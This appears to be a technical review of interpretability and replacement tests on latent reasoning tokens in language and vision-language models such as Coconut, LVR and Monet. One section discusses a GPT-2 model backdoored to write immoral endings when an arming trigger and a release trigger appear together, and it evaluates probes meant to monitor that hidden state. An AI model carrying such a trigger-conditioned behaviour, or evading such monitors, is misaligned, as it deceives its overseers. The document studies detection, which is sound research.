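If accumulated errors are the main cause of saturation, training a model on its own latent tokens should reduce it. Monet trains this way from the start and still saturates, though perhaps partly because its targets also saturate. Saturation can therefore occur without teacher forcing, but accumulated errors may still contribute to it in other models.

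### Preparing the closing marker

The hidden state that becomes a latent token can also be used to predict the next word. In Render-of-Thought, both training stages reward a high probability for the closing marker at the end of the span. The language-model head computes this probability from the direction and length of the hidden state, so training may push late states in a direction that favours the marker. If the model can't predict exactly when the span will end, its hidden states might shift in that direction several positions early.

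If this explanation is right, when the tokens converge depends on how far they are from the end of the span. A model trained to use a span twice as long should plateau later, even on the same problems. The probability the model assigns to the closing marker should also rise over the later tokens.

The evidence is mixed. Render-of-Thought does not reliably predict the closing marker, which suggests that its final latent states are not well prepared to produce it, although a partial shift towards the marker could still make tokens similar. In one version of ReaLVR, the vocabulary head decodes every latent token, including the early ones, as the first character of the closing tag. A component favouring the marker could therefore make a whole span more uniform, but this would not explain why similarity increases along the span.

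### Collapse in a text-only model

Averaging over targets and switching from correct inputs to the model's own outputs cannot explain convergence in Coconut, which has no target embeddings and trains on its own latent tokens. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's training could still collapse when they increased the number of latent steps to five, with two latent tokens per step. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell as low as 12.5%, below that of GPT-2 trained to answer immediately.

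Wei and colleagues measured the average distance between latent tokens and their distance from the centre of the model's word embeddings.

| Model | Distance between latent tokens | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| One latent step | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| Two latent steps | 23.46 | 28.82 |
| Four latent steps | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| Five latent steps, normal | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| Five latent steps, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
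| After adding SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

If all of a model's tokens lie equally far from the centre, the angle between two typical tokens, measured from that centre, is 60 degrees in the normal five-step model and only about 6 degrees in the failed model. The failed model's latent tokens moved away from the word embeddings together and became much more alike, so in this case the uniformity accompanied failed training rather than finished reasoning.

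The successful models show the opposite trend, with distances growing as the number of steps increases, so feeding hidden states back into a model doesn't necessarily make its tokens uniform. An average over all pairs could still hide convergence in the last few positions. Comparing a normal model with a failed one also doesn't show whether uniform tokens caused the failure or resulted from it.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of guidance for individual steps. Their remedy, SIM-CoT, adds a second model during training that must write out each reasoning step from the corresponding latent step alone, which would be impossible if the tokens were all alike. This training increased the distances between tokens and raised the accuracy of Coconut on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. It encourages distinct tokens but could counteract several causes of convergence, so its success doesn't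 show which one was responsible.

### Predictions and evidence

| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model has finished and holds its result | The plateau begins later on problems that need more steps, and extra latent tokens do no harm | Some looped models finish early and then idle. LVR converges too early for this to be likely, and longer spans reduce Render-of-Thought's accuracy |
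| The repeated update approaches a fixed point | Small changes to a latent token fade at later positions; the end point may differ between inputs | Blayney and colleagues found fixed points in three trained looped models and in untrained ones. The studies of latent visual tokens have not tested the effect of small changes |
| The loss favours an average target | Later tokens approach the average target and, with squared error, become shorter | LVR matches its targets about as well as their average would. Coconut's collapse needs another cause |
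| Errors accumulate | Correct earlier tokens restore the match with targets and the variety of later tokens | Viveiros and colleagues found gains of up to about 0.05 in the match with targets, but did not report the effect on variety |
| Late states prepare the closing marker | The plateau moves with the end of the span, and the marker becomes more probable | Render-of-Thought predicts the marker unreliably. In one ReaLVR model, a readout related to the closing tag appears at every position |

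## Reading content out of latent tokens

Latent tokens that point in nearly the same direction may still differ in a small component that carries information. Researchers look for this information by projecting the tokens onto the vocabulary, training probes on them, or comparing them with their target embeddings. All three methods can find information that the model never uses in its answer and miss information that the tokens hold in some other form.

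### Projecting latent tokens onto the vocabulary

The program skips the language-model head during a latent span, but a researcher can apply it to the latent tokens afterwards. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this vocabulary projection. The head's matrix has one column for each vocabulary token, and each token's score is the dot product of its column with the hidden state. In models such as Coconut and LVR, which feed the last hidden state back unchanged, the top-ranked token is the one the model would most probably have written at that point.

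The logit lens applies the same calculation to the hidden states of earlier layers. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses it on CODI in a task of repeated polynomial calculations to test whether the correct intermediate value becomes readable gradually or suspiciously early. According to the survey, such readings may be less accurate if a model's representation space rotates between layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes inconsistencies of this kind in Huginn, where the readability of a hidden state varied between recurrent blocks.

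A tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by applying a small learned transformation before the head. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, a LessWrong post, found that transformations trained on ordinary text worked better on CODI than ones trained on its latent tokens. The post suggests that this is because CODI's latent tokens stay close to the geometry of text.

Visual latent tokens can be much harder to read. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, Xiao and colleagues projected the latent tokens of a ReaLVR model based on Gemma-3-12B through its output head, leaving special tokens out of the ranking. Across 47 questions with eight latent tokens each, all 376 latent tokens gave the same top result, the character "<", with a probability of 1.0. The head itself was working, because it correctly predicted 7 after 2 and B after 7 when the model went on to write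 the answer "27B".

In training, a closing tag beginning with "<" follows every latent span. Xiao and colleagues attribute the readout to this pattern, which the model learned in its first training stage. The latent tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the column for "<", compared with 0.02 for a random column.

A cosine of 0.41 means that the "<" direction accounts for only about 17% of a latent token's squared length ($0.41^2 \approx 0.17$). The other 83% is perpendicular to that direction and could differ from question to question. The projection hides this remainder because softmax gives a word that scores 20 points above another about 485 million times the probability. So the result shows that these tokens don't spell out a chain of reasoning in words, but it doesn't show that they are empty. Researchers could check for other content by subtracting the "<" component from every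 latent token and ranking the words again.

Other models give less uniform readouts. *Lapras* (2026) describes a language model for time series with six latent tokens, and measures the spread of each token's distribution over words as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits. This equals 1 if a single word has all the probability, as with the Gemma tokens, and $n$ if $n$ words share it equally. It averages about 22 in the example shown. The paper concludes that each latent token keeps several continuations open, though a vector that isn't close to any word could also produce a broad distribution.

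### Arithmetic steps in text-only models

In small models trained on written arithmetic, the projection often yields the expected numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using six latent tokens. They first ended the latent span early to test whether the models needed it. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach their usual answer, so the rest of the study covers only arithmetic, where the models did need some.

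They then took the ten highest-ranked words at each latent position and searched them for a complete reference solution. The search required the numbers in each calculation to appear before its result. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudoku puzzles. The intermediate results are 30 and 40, and the answer is 70. In Coconut's readout, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at some position in the span, in that order.

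Depending on the model, the search found a full reference solution for 65% to 93% of the problems answered correctly, and for a smaller share of those answered incorrectly. Six positions with ten words each give 60 candidates, so some small numbers will match by chance. Comparing with wrong answers only partly controls for this, because the search also requires the correct result to be among the top candidates for the answer, and correct answers meet that condition automatically.

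A further test by Dilgren and Wiegreffe doesn't need a reference solution. They propose calculation steps from the readout, modify the prompt, and check whether the readout changes as those steps imply it should. This produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Passing this test is better evidence than a list of matching numbers, since a number that appears by chance would be unlikely to change in the right way.

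The contrast with ReaLVR probably comes from how the tokens are trained. Coconut's latent tokens replace written calculations whose results are often single words in the vocabulary. ReaLVR's are trained on image features, and an object's position or a surface's texture may have no matching word.

### Probes and their baselines

Probes can detect properties that no single word expresses. The usual choice is logistic regression, which predicts a label from a hidden state $h$ by

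$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The researcher fits only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. High accuracy on new examples means that weighted sums of the numbers in $h$ can separate the labels.

Accuracy on the training examples means little because hidden states have so many dimensions. With 2,048 numbers per vector and 191 questions, a linear classifier can usually separate the questions perfectly even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they divide the questions into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set.

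A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, because if 60% of the questions have the same label, a probe that ignores its input can score 60%. In a random-label control, researchers give each question an arbitrary label and repeat the whole procedure. They subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones and call the difference selectivity.

This control can expose a probe that memorises its examples when the same items occur in both training and testing. It is weaker when every question occurs only once, because any probe, simple or powerful, then scores near chance on the random labels of unseen questions. That result confirms that test labels haven't leaked into training, but it can't show whether the probe combined pieces of information that the model had not yet combined.

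Researchers can test whether the latent span added anything by training the same probe on a hidden state from before the span. Xiao and colleagues did this with a probe that predicted which BLINK task a question belonged to. They also clustered the vectors without using the labels and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the tasks. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

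| Hidden state | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe | Match between clusters and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the latent span | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.95 |
| Average of the latent tokens | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.39 |
| Last latent token | 99.7% | 96.8% | 0.13 |
| Final hidden state | 99.5% | 96.4% | 0.27 |

Directly after the Gemma readout, the paper cites a probe's 99.9% accuracy at identifying the task from averaged latent tokens as evidence that such states aren't empty. That figure comes from its tests of LVR, not Gemma. LVR's averages do carry information about the task, even though they are nearly parallel, but the probe did equally well before the first latent token, so identifying the task didn't require the latent span. The question's wording is probably enough, because a counting question reads differently from one about a jigsaw.

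The clusters show a change that probe accuracy misses. Before the span, the vectors differ mainly by task, and grouping them by distance nearly recovers it. By the last latent token this is no longer true, though a trained probe still identifies the task almost every time. A similarity matrix would show the task becoming less prominent, which readers could easily mistake for a loss of the information.

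### Probing for misaligned reasoning

Ramjee used probes as a safety monitor on the GPT-2 model that writes immoral endings only when a prompt contains both an arming trigger and a release trigger. Ramjee wanted to detect the armed state while the model's output still looked harmless.

He trained a separate probe at each of the six latent positions to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with the release trigger alone. He then tested the probes on a different pair, prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger. Since the model nearly always writes moral endings in both cases, a probe that had only learned to predict the ending would do little better than chance (50%).

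| Latent position | Accuracy on the training pair | Accuracy on the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans immorally at first and then suppresses the plan, so a monitor should concentrate on the early latent tokens. The probes do detect something that the output doesn't reveal. But in both pairs, only one class contains the arming trigger, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of that token in the hidden state, even if no immoral reasoning took place. Those traces might fade with distance from the prompt, which would produce the same decline from 89% to 58%.

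Testing a neutral trigger would help separate these explanations. If the model had also learned a token with no moral significance, and the probe did not react to it, the case that the probe detects misaligned reasoning would be stronger. Monitoring would also be harder in practice, because Ramjee knew which prompts would arm the model and could label the training data accordingly.

### Comparing latent tokens with a target

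Comparing a latent token with its target embedding tests whether the token contains the specific content it was trained to hold. In visual models, Viveiros and colleagues found that generated latent tokens were relatively dissimilar to their targets, and their retrieval test rarely picked out the right target. A constant offset or a rotation could cause this mismatch even if all the content were present, so some researchers fit a map from one set of vectors to the other before comparing them.

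Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for text-only models in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three language models with three to eight billion parameters, using six latent tokens. Neither method sets a target for each latent token, so they built one from the model's written reasoning by taking the last-layer hidden state at the end of each written step. They averaged a few neighbouring latent tokens to represent the corresponding step, and compared the two sets of vectors on 1,000 school arithmetic problems.

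Chang and colleagues found that a linear map from latent tokens to written steps raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 over the unmapped vectors. When they projected the averaged latent tokens onto the vocabulary, the top-ranked word matched the written step 38% of the time. They also report high centred kernel alignment, which measures whether problems that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in the other. They conclude from these results that latent tokens are compressed and faithful encodings of the reasoning steps.

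The evidence for "faithful" is weaker than it looks, because a map can gain a lot over unmapped vectors by learning only what written steps have in common. Suppose the hidden states of written steps have an average cosine of 0.8 with one another. If a map ignored the latent token and always produced their average, its output would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 0.89, with a typical step. To rule this out, a researcher could train the same map on mismatched pairs, with each latent token matched to a step from another problem, just as random labels are used as a control for a classifier.

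The other two measures have similar weaknesses. Chang and colleagues compared the 38% with random guessing, but digits and arithmetic signs occur in nearly every solution, so the steps of a different problem would be a stricter baseline. They calculated the kernel alignment on batches of 64 steps. With so few vectors in thousands of dimensions, the standard formula can give high values even for unrelated data.

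Even if the latent tokens encode the written steps, the models seldom depended on them. Removing all the latent tokens changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing them with latent tokens from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought with one from another problem changed 95.0%. One small edit, which Chang and colleagues chose because it made the correct answer more likely, changed 24.1%. A targeted edit to a latent token can therefore change the answer, although the token's ordinary content makes little difference.

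### Five versions of one visual model

Zhang and colleagues combined target comparison, probes and a replacement test on the same models in *Cosine Misleads*, released in June 2026. They trained the five versions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 438,000 questions from Visual-CoT:

- LVR follows the standard recipe, with one run of latent tokens and a squared-distance loss.
- N-LVR adds random noise to the target embeddings that the model receives as input. The targets in the loss stay clean.
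- D-LVR removes the distance loss after 1,500 of the 2,500 training steps.
- P-LVR-2 splits the span into two stages. The model first matches an enlarged box around the relevant region, then the region itself.
- P-LVR-3 inserts a stage without targets between those two.

The table gives each version's cosine similarity to its targets, its accuracy on the 191 questions of V\*, and the accuracy of linear probes that predict the letter of the correct answer. The probes take as input the average hidden state over the question's words, the last latent token, and the "answer state", the hidden state from which the head produces the answer.

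| Version | Cosine with targets | Accuracy on V\* | Probe on the question | Probe on the latent token | Probe on the answer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.555 | 70.2% | 54.4% | 32.5% | 69.1% |
| N-LVR | 0.556 | 71.7% | 57.5% | 41.9% | 66.0% |
| D-LVR | 0.464 | 69.6% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 64.9% |
| P-LVR-2 | 0.777 | 57.1% | 47.0% | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| P-LVR-3 | 0.769 | 57.1% | 43.9% | 34.6% | 48.7% |

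#### Alignment and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the −0.94 correlation between alignment and accuracy by simulating random variation in each version's score on V\*, and got a 95% interval from −0.99 to −0.61. The interval doesn't cover the variation that would come from retraining the five versions or choosing different ones.

The correlation depends on the two staged versions, which differ from the other three in more than alignment. They generate 16 latent tokens per stage, while the others generate eight in total, so the longer span or the staging itself may have lowered their accuracy.

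Zhang and colleagues also measured the cosine and the accuracy under different conditions. They measured the cosine on Visual-CoT under teacher forcing, with correct embeddings at the earlier positions, and the accuracy on V\* in free-running generation. A version could therefore predict targets well from correct embeddings but produce poor latent tokens when it conditions on its own earlier ones.

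#### Where the answer can be decoded

The probes get 49% to 69% of the letters right at the answer state but only 33% to 42% at the latent token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer forms downstream of the latent tokens. A is the correct letter for 71 of the 191 V\* questions, so always guessing A scores 37%, compared with 25% if the four letters were equally common. Only the probe on N-LVR's latent token beats 37%, by less than five points and with a standard error of almost four. There is little sign that any of these latent tokens reveals the answer.

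A random-label control doesn't correct for this imbalance, because it assigns the four letters with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues report selectivity above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 points at the latent token for every version. For N-LVR, selectivity below 10 points would require an accuracy of at least 31.9% on random labels, where 25% is expected, so a single random assignment over 191 questions is evidently a noisy baseline.

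The probe on the question, which uses hidden states from before the latent span, beats the probe on the latent token in every version, by 9 to 29 points. Averaging over many words may give it an advantage over a probe on a single vector. Still, much of the information about the answer is available before the model produces any latent tokens, so the model could easily bypass them.

A latent token can contain the visual evidence needed to answer a question even when a linear probe cannot decode the correct letter from it. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a car, and the latent token encodes red. The probe would still fail, because the correct letter depends on the order of the options, which varies between questions.

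Small samples can also cause a probe to miss information. Zhang and colleagues used the probes to calculate a lower bound on how much information a hidden state carries about the answer:

$$\text{information} \ge H - \text{CE}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answer letters, 1.267 nats, and CE is the probe's average prediction loss on new questions. At N-LVR's answer state the loss is 1.307, so the bound is zero. This means only that this probe failed to establish any information, since the model's own head reads the correct answer from the same state for about 72% of the questions. The probe often chose the right letter but was overconfident when wrong.

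Across the five versions, probe accuracy at the answer state correlates at 0.98 with accuracy on V\*. Some correlation is expected because the model's head reads its answer from the same state. Zhang and colleagues note that the correlation stays above 0.96 if they remove any one version, but that always leaves at least one of the two staged versions in. Without both staged versions, the correlation across the remaining three is only 0.01. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflects the same contrast between staged and other versions as the cosine result.

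#### Corrupting the latent tokens

Zhang and colleagues then altered every latent token during generation and measured the change in accuracy. They set the tokens to zero, added random noise of three sizes, or swapped in tokens the model had produced for another question. The smallest noise was well below the normal spread of the token values, and the largest was about equal to it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

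| Version | Zeros | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise | Another question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | −2.6 | −1.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| N-LVR | −2.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| D-LVR | −1.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| P-LVR-2 | 0.0 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| P-LVR-3 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +4.2 | +3.1 | +2.6 |

The largest change is an improvement of 4.2 points. One question is worth about half a point, so the largest gain is eight questions and the largest loss is five. On average, then, these models answer about as well without the proper content of their latent tokens. These are net changes, however, so some answers may have become wrong while others became right.

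LVR and N-LVR have almost the same cosine, but swapping in another question's tokens raises LVR's accuracy and lowers N-LVR's. Zhang and colleagues infer that N-LVR's own latent tokens help while LVR's hurt. The accuracy changes are too small to tell the versions apart, since they amount to three questions for LVR and one for N-LVR, and repeating the swap with different donors moved the results by up to one point.

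If the content of the latent tokens hardly matters, it can't explain why the versions differ in accuracy by 13 points or more. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss on latent tokens changes weights that the model also uses to read images and write answers, so it can improve or damage the answers without acting through the latent tokens. This is plausible, but the corruption test leaves the number of latent positions unchanged, so it can't separate the effect of changed weights from that of a longer span in the staged versions.

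All five versions share one small base model, one training set and one random seed, and none went through reinforcement learning. The experiment is more convincing on bypass than on the correlations, because each version is a separate test of whether its answers depend on its latent tokens, and all five give a similar result. Wider replacement tests are needed to show how far this holds for other models.

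### Answering new questions from latent tokens alone

A more direct way to look for visual evidence in latent tokens is to ask the model questions that require it. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning*, Li and colleagues collected the latent tokens that Monet generated for questions from V\*. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the same image regions, each about a different attribute from the original question. If the original asked about an object's colour, a new one might ask about its material. Monet had to answer the new questions from the latent tokens, without the image.

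It did worse than a baseline that guesses from the question text alone. With the image, both Monet and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 23 of the 30 questions correctly (76.67%), so most of the questions were answerable. Unlike a probe for the answer letter, this test lets the model read the options and match them to whatever the latent tokens contain. Li and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens preserve little usable visual content.

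Empty latent tokens wouldn't explain a score below guessing, however, because the model could ignore them and guess as well as it does without them. The tokens may have disrupted the model, since Monet's training doesn't prepare it to answer from latent tokens with no image in the context. A suitable control would put the region's actual image embeddings in the same positions. If the model failed with those too, the problem would be the format of the test.

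The questions also test for more than latent reasoning requires. A latent token can help identify a colour without recording the material, and good reasoning might discard that information. With 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, the test can rule out a rich and readily usable picture of the region, but not a narrow record of the one detail needed to answer the original question.

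## Replacing latent tokens to see whether the answer changes

Probes and readouts show what information can be extracted from a latent token, but not whether the model uses it. A more direct test is to overwrite the whole latent span before the model answers. *Cosine Misleads* tested five small versions of LVR this way, and they lost almost no accuracy. Other groups have run the same test on better-known models, and their results depend partly on what they replaced the latent tokens with.

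### The logic of the test

Viveiros and colleagues describe a replacement test as a comparison between

$$P(y \mid x, \hat z) \quad \text{and} \quad P(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(z = z')),$$

where $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the image and question, $\hat z$ is the model's own latent span and $z'$ is the replacement. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that the researcher has set the value. This matters because latent tokens depend on the image. A blurred image might produce both odd latent tokens and a wrong answer, and the two would then go together even if the model never used the tokens. Setting the tokens by hand while keeping the image the same breaks that link.

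If $z'$ contains no information about the correct answer and accuracy stays the same, the model did not need the content of its own latent tokens to reach that accuracy. One such replacement is enough to show this, even if other replacements lower accuracy.

This conclusion applies only to the benchmark tested, and harder problems might need the content of the latent tokens. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. The latent tokens may still be informative, because the model can also get the answer directly from the image, as *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points out.

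Nor does an unchanged accuracy show that training with latent tokens was useless, since any benefit to the model's weights would survive the replacement.

### What to put in place of the latent tokens

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | All content | The number of steps, with vectors of a length the model has never met |
| Random noise | All content | The number of steps |
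| Matched noise | All content | The number of steps and the usual range of each number |
| One fixed vector, such as an average | Everything that varies between examples or positions | Whatever all latent tokens share |
| Another example's tokens | Everything specific to this example | Realistic vectors, and whatever the two examples have in common |
| No span | The content and the extra steps | The boundary markers, unless the researcher removes them too |

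Matched noise has the same mean and spread as real latent tokens, but it can still differ from anything the model normally receives. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chemistry, notes that such noise preserves the statistics of each coordinate but not their joint distribution. Suppose real latent tokens are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Drawing each number separately from 1 and −1 would produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1) half the time, and the model has never received either vector.

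Replacing the latent tokens with those from another example avoids this problem, but may change the input too little. The latent spans that LanteRn generates for different questions are nearly parallel, so swapping two of them hardly alters the input. The answer would then stay the same whether or not the model uses its latent tokens. Viveiros and colleagues instead take a region of an unrelated image and compute target embeddings from it, as in training. These embeddings vary more than the generated tokens, except in Monet.

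Removing the span also takes away steps of computation. If accuracy holds up even then, the extra steps were as dispensable as the content.

### Monet and Mirage

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning*, Li and colleagues replaced Monet's latent tokens with a single fixed vector, the same at every latent position and for every question. The table compares the results with those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Monet was built from.

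| Benchmark | Base model | Monet, own tokens | Monet, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 76.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| HR-Bench-4K | 68.0 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 45.8 | 46.9 | 46.2 |

The gain on V\* equals one more correct answer. The losses on the other two benchmarks are a point or less, though Monet beats the base model there by only 3.1 and 1.1 points. Monet's advantage is largest on V\*, and it keeps all of that advantage without any latent content specific to the question.

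Li and colleagues tested Mirage on route-planning puzzles, replacing its latent tokens in four ways. When they used noise, they matched its mean and standard deviation to those of the original tokens.

| Version | Own tokens | Fixed vector | Noise added | Noise instead | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage, stage one | 64.2 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Mirage, stage two | 77.0 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 35.5 |

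Seven of the eight changes are below one point. The exception is a loss of 41.5 points when stage two receives vectors close to zero, and Li and colleagues report that the model then starts repeating itself. Pure noise contains no more information about the puzzle than near-zero vectors do, but it lowers the score by only 0.8 points, so the loss of content can't explain the collapse.

Li and colleagues contrast these results with those of their own model, CapImagine, which describes in words what a helper image would show. When they had another language model rewrite these descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. CapImagine clearly uses its written reasoning. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the rewritten text steers the model toward a wrong answer, which a fixed vector does not do.

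### Four models, and what happens with the true targets

Viveiros and colleagues tested ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet, the last two before and after reinforcement learning. They also gave each model the true target embeddings to see whether better latent tokens would help. The table shows percentage accuracy on 3,000 questions from Visual-CoT.

| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, before | LanteRn, after | Monet, before | Monet, after |
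|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| No span | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| True targets | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |

For every model, at least one uninformative replacement lowers the score by no more than a point. Replacing the latent tokens with their true targets barely helps. It raises LVR's score by four points and that of Monet after reinforcement learning by three, but in both cases an uninformative replacement does almost as well or better. In all six columns, the best uninformative replacement scores within one point of the true targets.

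These models gain little even from perfect latent tokens. This matters for the debate about collapse because it suggests that poor token quality doesn't explain why the models ignore them. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the small gain to the training data, where the target is usually part of an image the model can already see. They then retrained LanteRn on data that made the latent tokens necessary.

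LVR scores five points higher on Visual-CoT and BLINK with no latent span than with its own tokens, and nearly six points higher on GQA, a set of multi-step questions. Tokens from an unrelated image give roughly the same accuracy as its own. LVR's answers therefore do depend on whether a normal-looking latent span is present, and the span seems to lower accuracy on these sets. On V\* the difference is only one point.

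To check whether differences could be due to chance, Viveiros and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same questions with its own latent tokens and with each replacement. They would conclude that a model relied on its latent tokens only if those tokens beat every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark passed at the 5% significance level. On Visual-CoT, ILVR did significantly worse both when zeros replaced its latent tokens and when the latent span was removed, but slightly better with tokens from an unrelated image.

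The requirement is strict, and it could miss a benefit of a few points on V\* (191 questions) and BLINK (265 questions). This is less likely on Visual-CoT because its sample is large.

Replacing latent tokens also can't change the answer if the model never opens a latent span. On GQA, ILVR opened one for only 1.1% of questions and scored 83.9% under every condition, so we can't infer from this result how it uses latent tokens.

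### When a drop reflects unfamiliar input

Results for Monet before reinforcement learning show that a single replacement can be misleading about how much a model depends on its latent tokens. On Visual-CoT, replacing the tokens with zeros cuts accuracy from 76% to 41%, but replacing them with tokens from an unrelated image leaves it at 75%. The gap is wider on GQA, where Monet scores 70.2% with its own tokens, 69.8% with those from an unrelated image, 41.7% with noise, 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% with no latent span. Accuracy seems to depend on having tokens that resemble real latent tokens, but hardly on whether their content is right for the image.

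Input unlike anything in training can disturb all the computation that follows. Viveiros and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes from the text directly after the span to the latent positions. When zeros replaced the model's own tokens, this share rose from 1.9% to 7.1% in the version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning, and from 0.5% to 2.2% in LanteRn. Zeros are therefore not a neutral replacement, though the extra attention does not always do harm, since neither model lost more than a point of accuracy on Visual-CoT.

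Scoring can also cause a drop in measured accuracy. The version of Monet trained with reinforcement learning sometimes stopped without stating a final answer when Viveiros and colleagues changed or removed its latent tokens. To avoid counting these missing answers as reasoning failures, the researchers appended the opening of an answer sentence and let the model complete it.

Render-of-Thought is the most extreme case. Its designers published no replacement test, but Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, ran one:

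| Latent tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 43% |
| Another problem's | 42% |
| A constant | 43% |
| Random vectors of matched length | 1% |
| None | 1% |

Wei and colleagues describe the latent tokens as interchangeable control signals, meaning that the model relies on their presence but not on what they record about the problem. An accuracy of 1% probably means the model can no longer produce a proper answer, since the version trained to answer immediately scored 26.2% on GSM8k-Aug. Even noise of the right length is too unfamiliar for this model, although Mirage tolerated matched noise easily.

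The result also weakens the favourable reading of the plateau, that the later tokens hold context about the problem that the answer needs. If they did, replacing the whole span, including the early positions, with a constant should have reduced accuracy, but it did not.

A drop is therefore better evidence that the model depends on the tokens' content when realistic tokens from another example also cause it. If only zeros, noise or removal cause it, the model may just be reacting to a broken format.

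### A model built to favour latent content

One objection to the tests so far is that the models' latent tokens are so alike across inputs that they may contain little for an answer to use. Guo and colleagues designed MVH to address this. Its latent tokens vary far more between inputs than those of Monet or the final ILVR, so if latent tokens ever work as a visual memory, they should do so in MVH. MVH also averages 69.7% over four benchmarks of fine visual detail, compared with 67.6% for Monet and 67.0% for ILVR.

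Guo and colleagues distinguished three possible sources of a gain: the contents of the latent tokens, the boundary markers, and the format (the presence, position and length of the span). They compared two training stages for each of MVH, ILVR and Monet.

| Version | Points lost when contents change | Donor's answer adopted | Gained questions kept with markers alone | Points lost when markers are zeroed |
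|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, before reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 7.7% | 94% | 58.5 |
| MVH, after | 1.2 | 9.2% | 97% | 37.8 |
| ILVR, stage one | 0.3 | 5.7% | 100% | 65.1 |
| ILVR, stage two | 0.6 | 5.3% | 92% | 0.1 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 11.0% | 78% | −0.2 |
| Monet, after | 2.4 | 12.7% | 43% | 1.9 |

The first column gives the average effect of replacing the latent tokens with zeros, matched noise or a fixed vector for each position. Average accuracy changes by at most 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Monet's losses are larger than those Li and colleagues found with a fixed vector alone, perhaps because zeros and noise are more disruptive. MVH's latent tokens differ from one question to the next, unlike those of the other models. It still loses only slightly more than a point, so adding that variety did not make its answers depend on it.

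**Restoring a missing image.** Guo and colleagues next collected MVH's latent tokens with the image present, blanked the image, and inserted the tokens into the new run. On V\*, accuracy was 84.5% with the image, 22.8% without it, and 27.6% with the inserted tokens. The share of the gap that the tokens recovered is

$$\frac{0.276 - 0.228}{0.845 - 0.228} \approx 0.078,$$

or 7.8%. This rests on 58 questions, of which the model got 16 right with the inserted tokens and 13 of 57 without them. The 95% interval runs from −15.2% to 28.6%, so the tokens might recover over a quarter of the gap or none of it. Guo and colleagues call the test supporting evidence only.

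Guo and colleagues also replaced a question's latent tokens with hidden states from a real run on another question, the donor, inserted at the same layer and positions. This addresses the objection that zeros and noise are unnatural. To check the procedure, they replaced a question's states with its own, which left accuracy almost unchanged. If the states carried an answer, the model should sometimes have given the donor's answer. It did so 5.3% to 12.7% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

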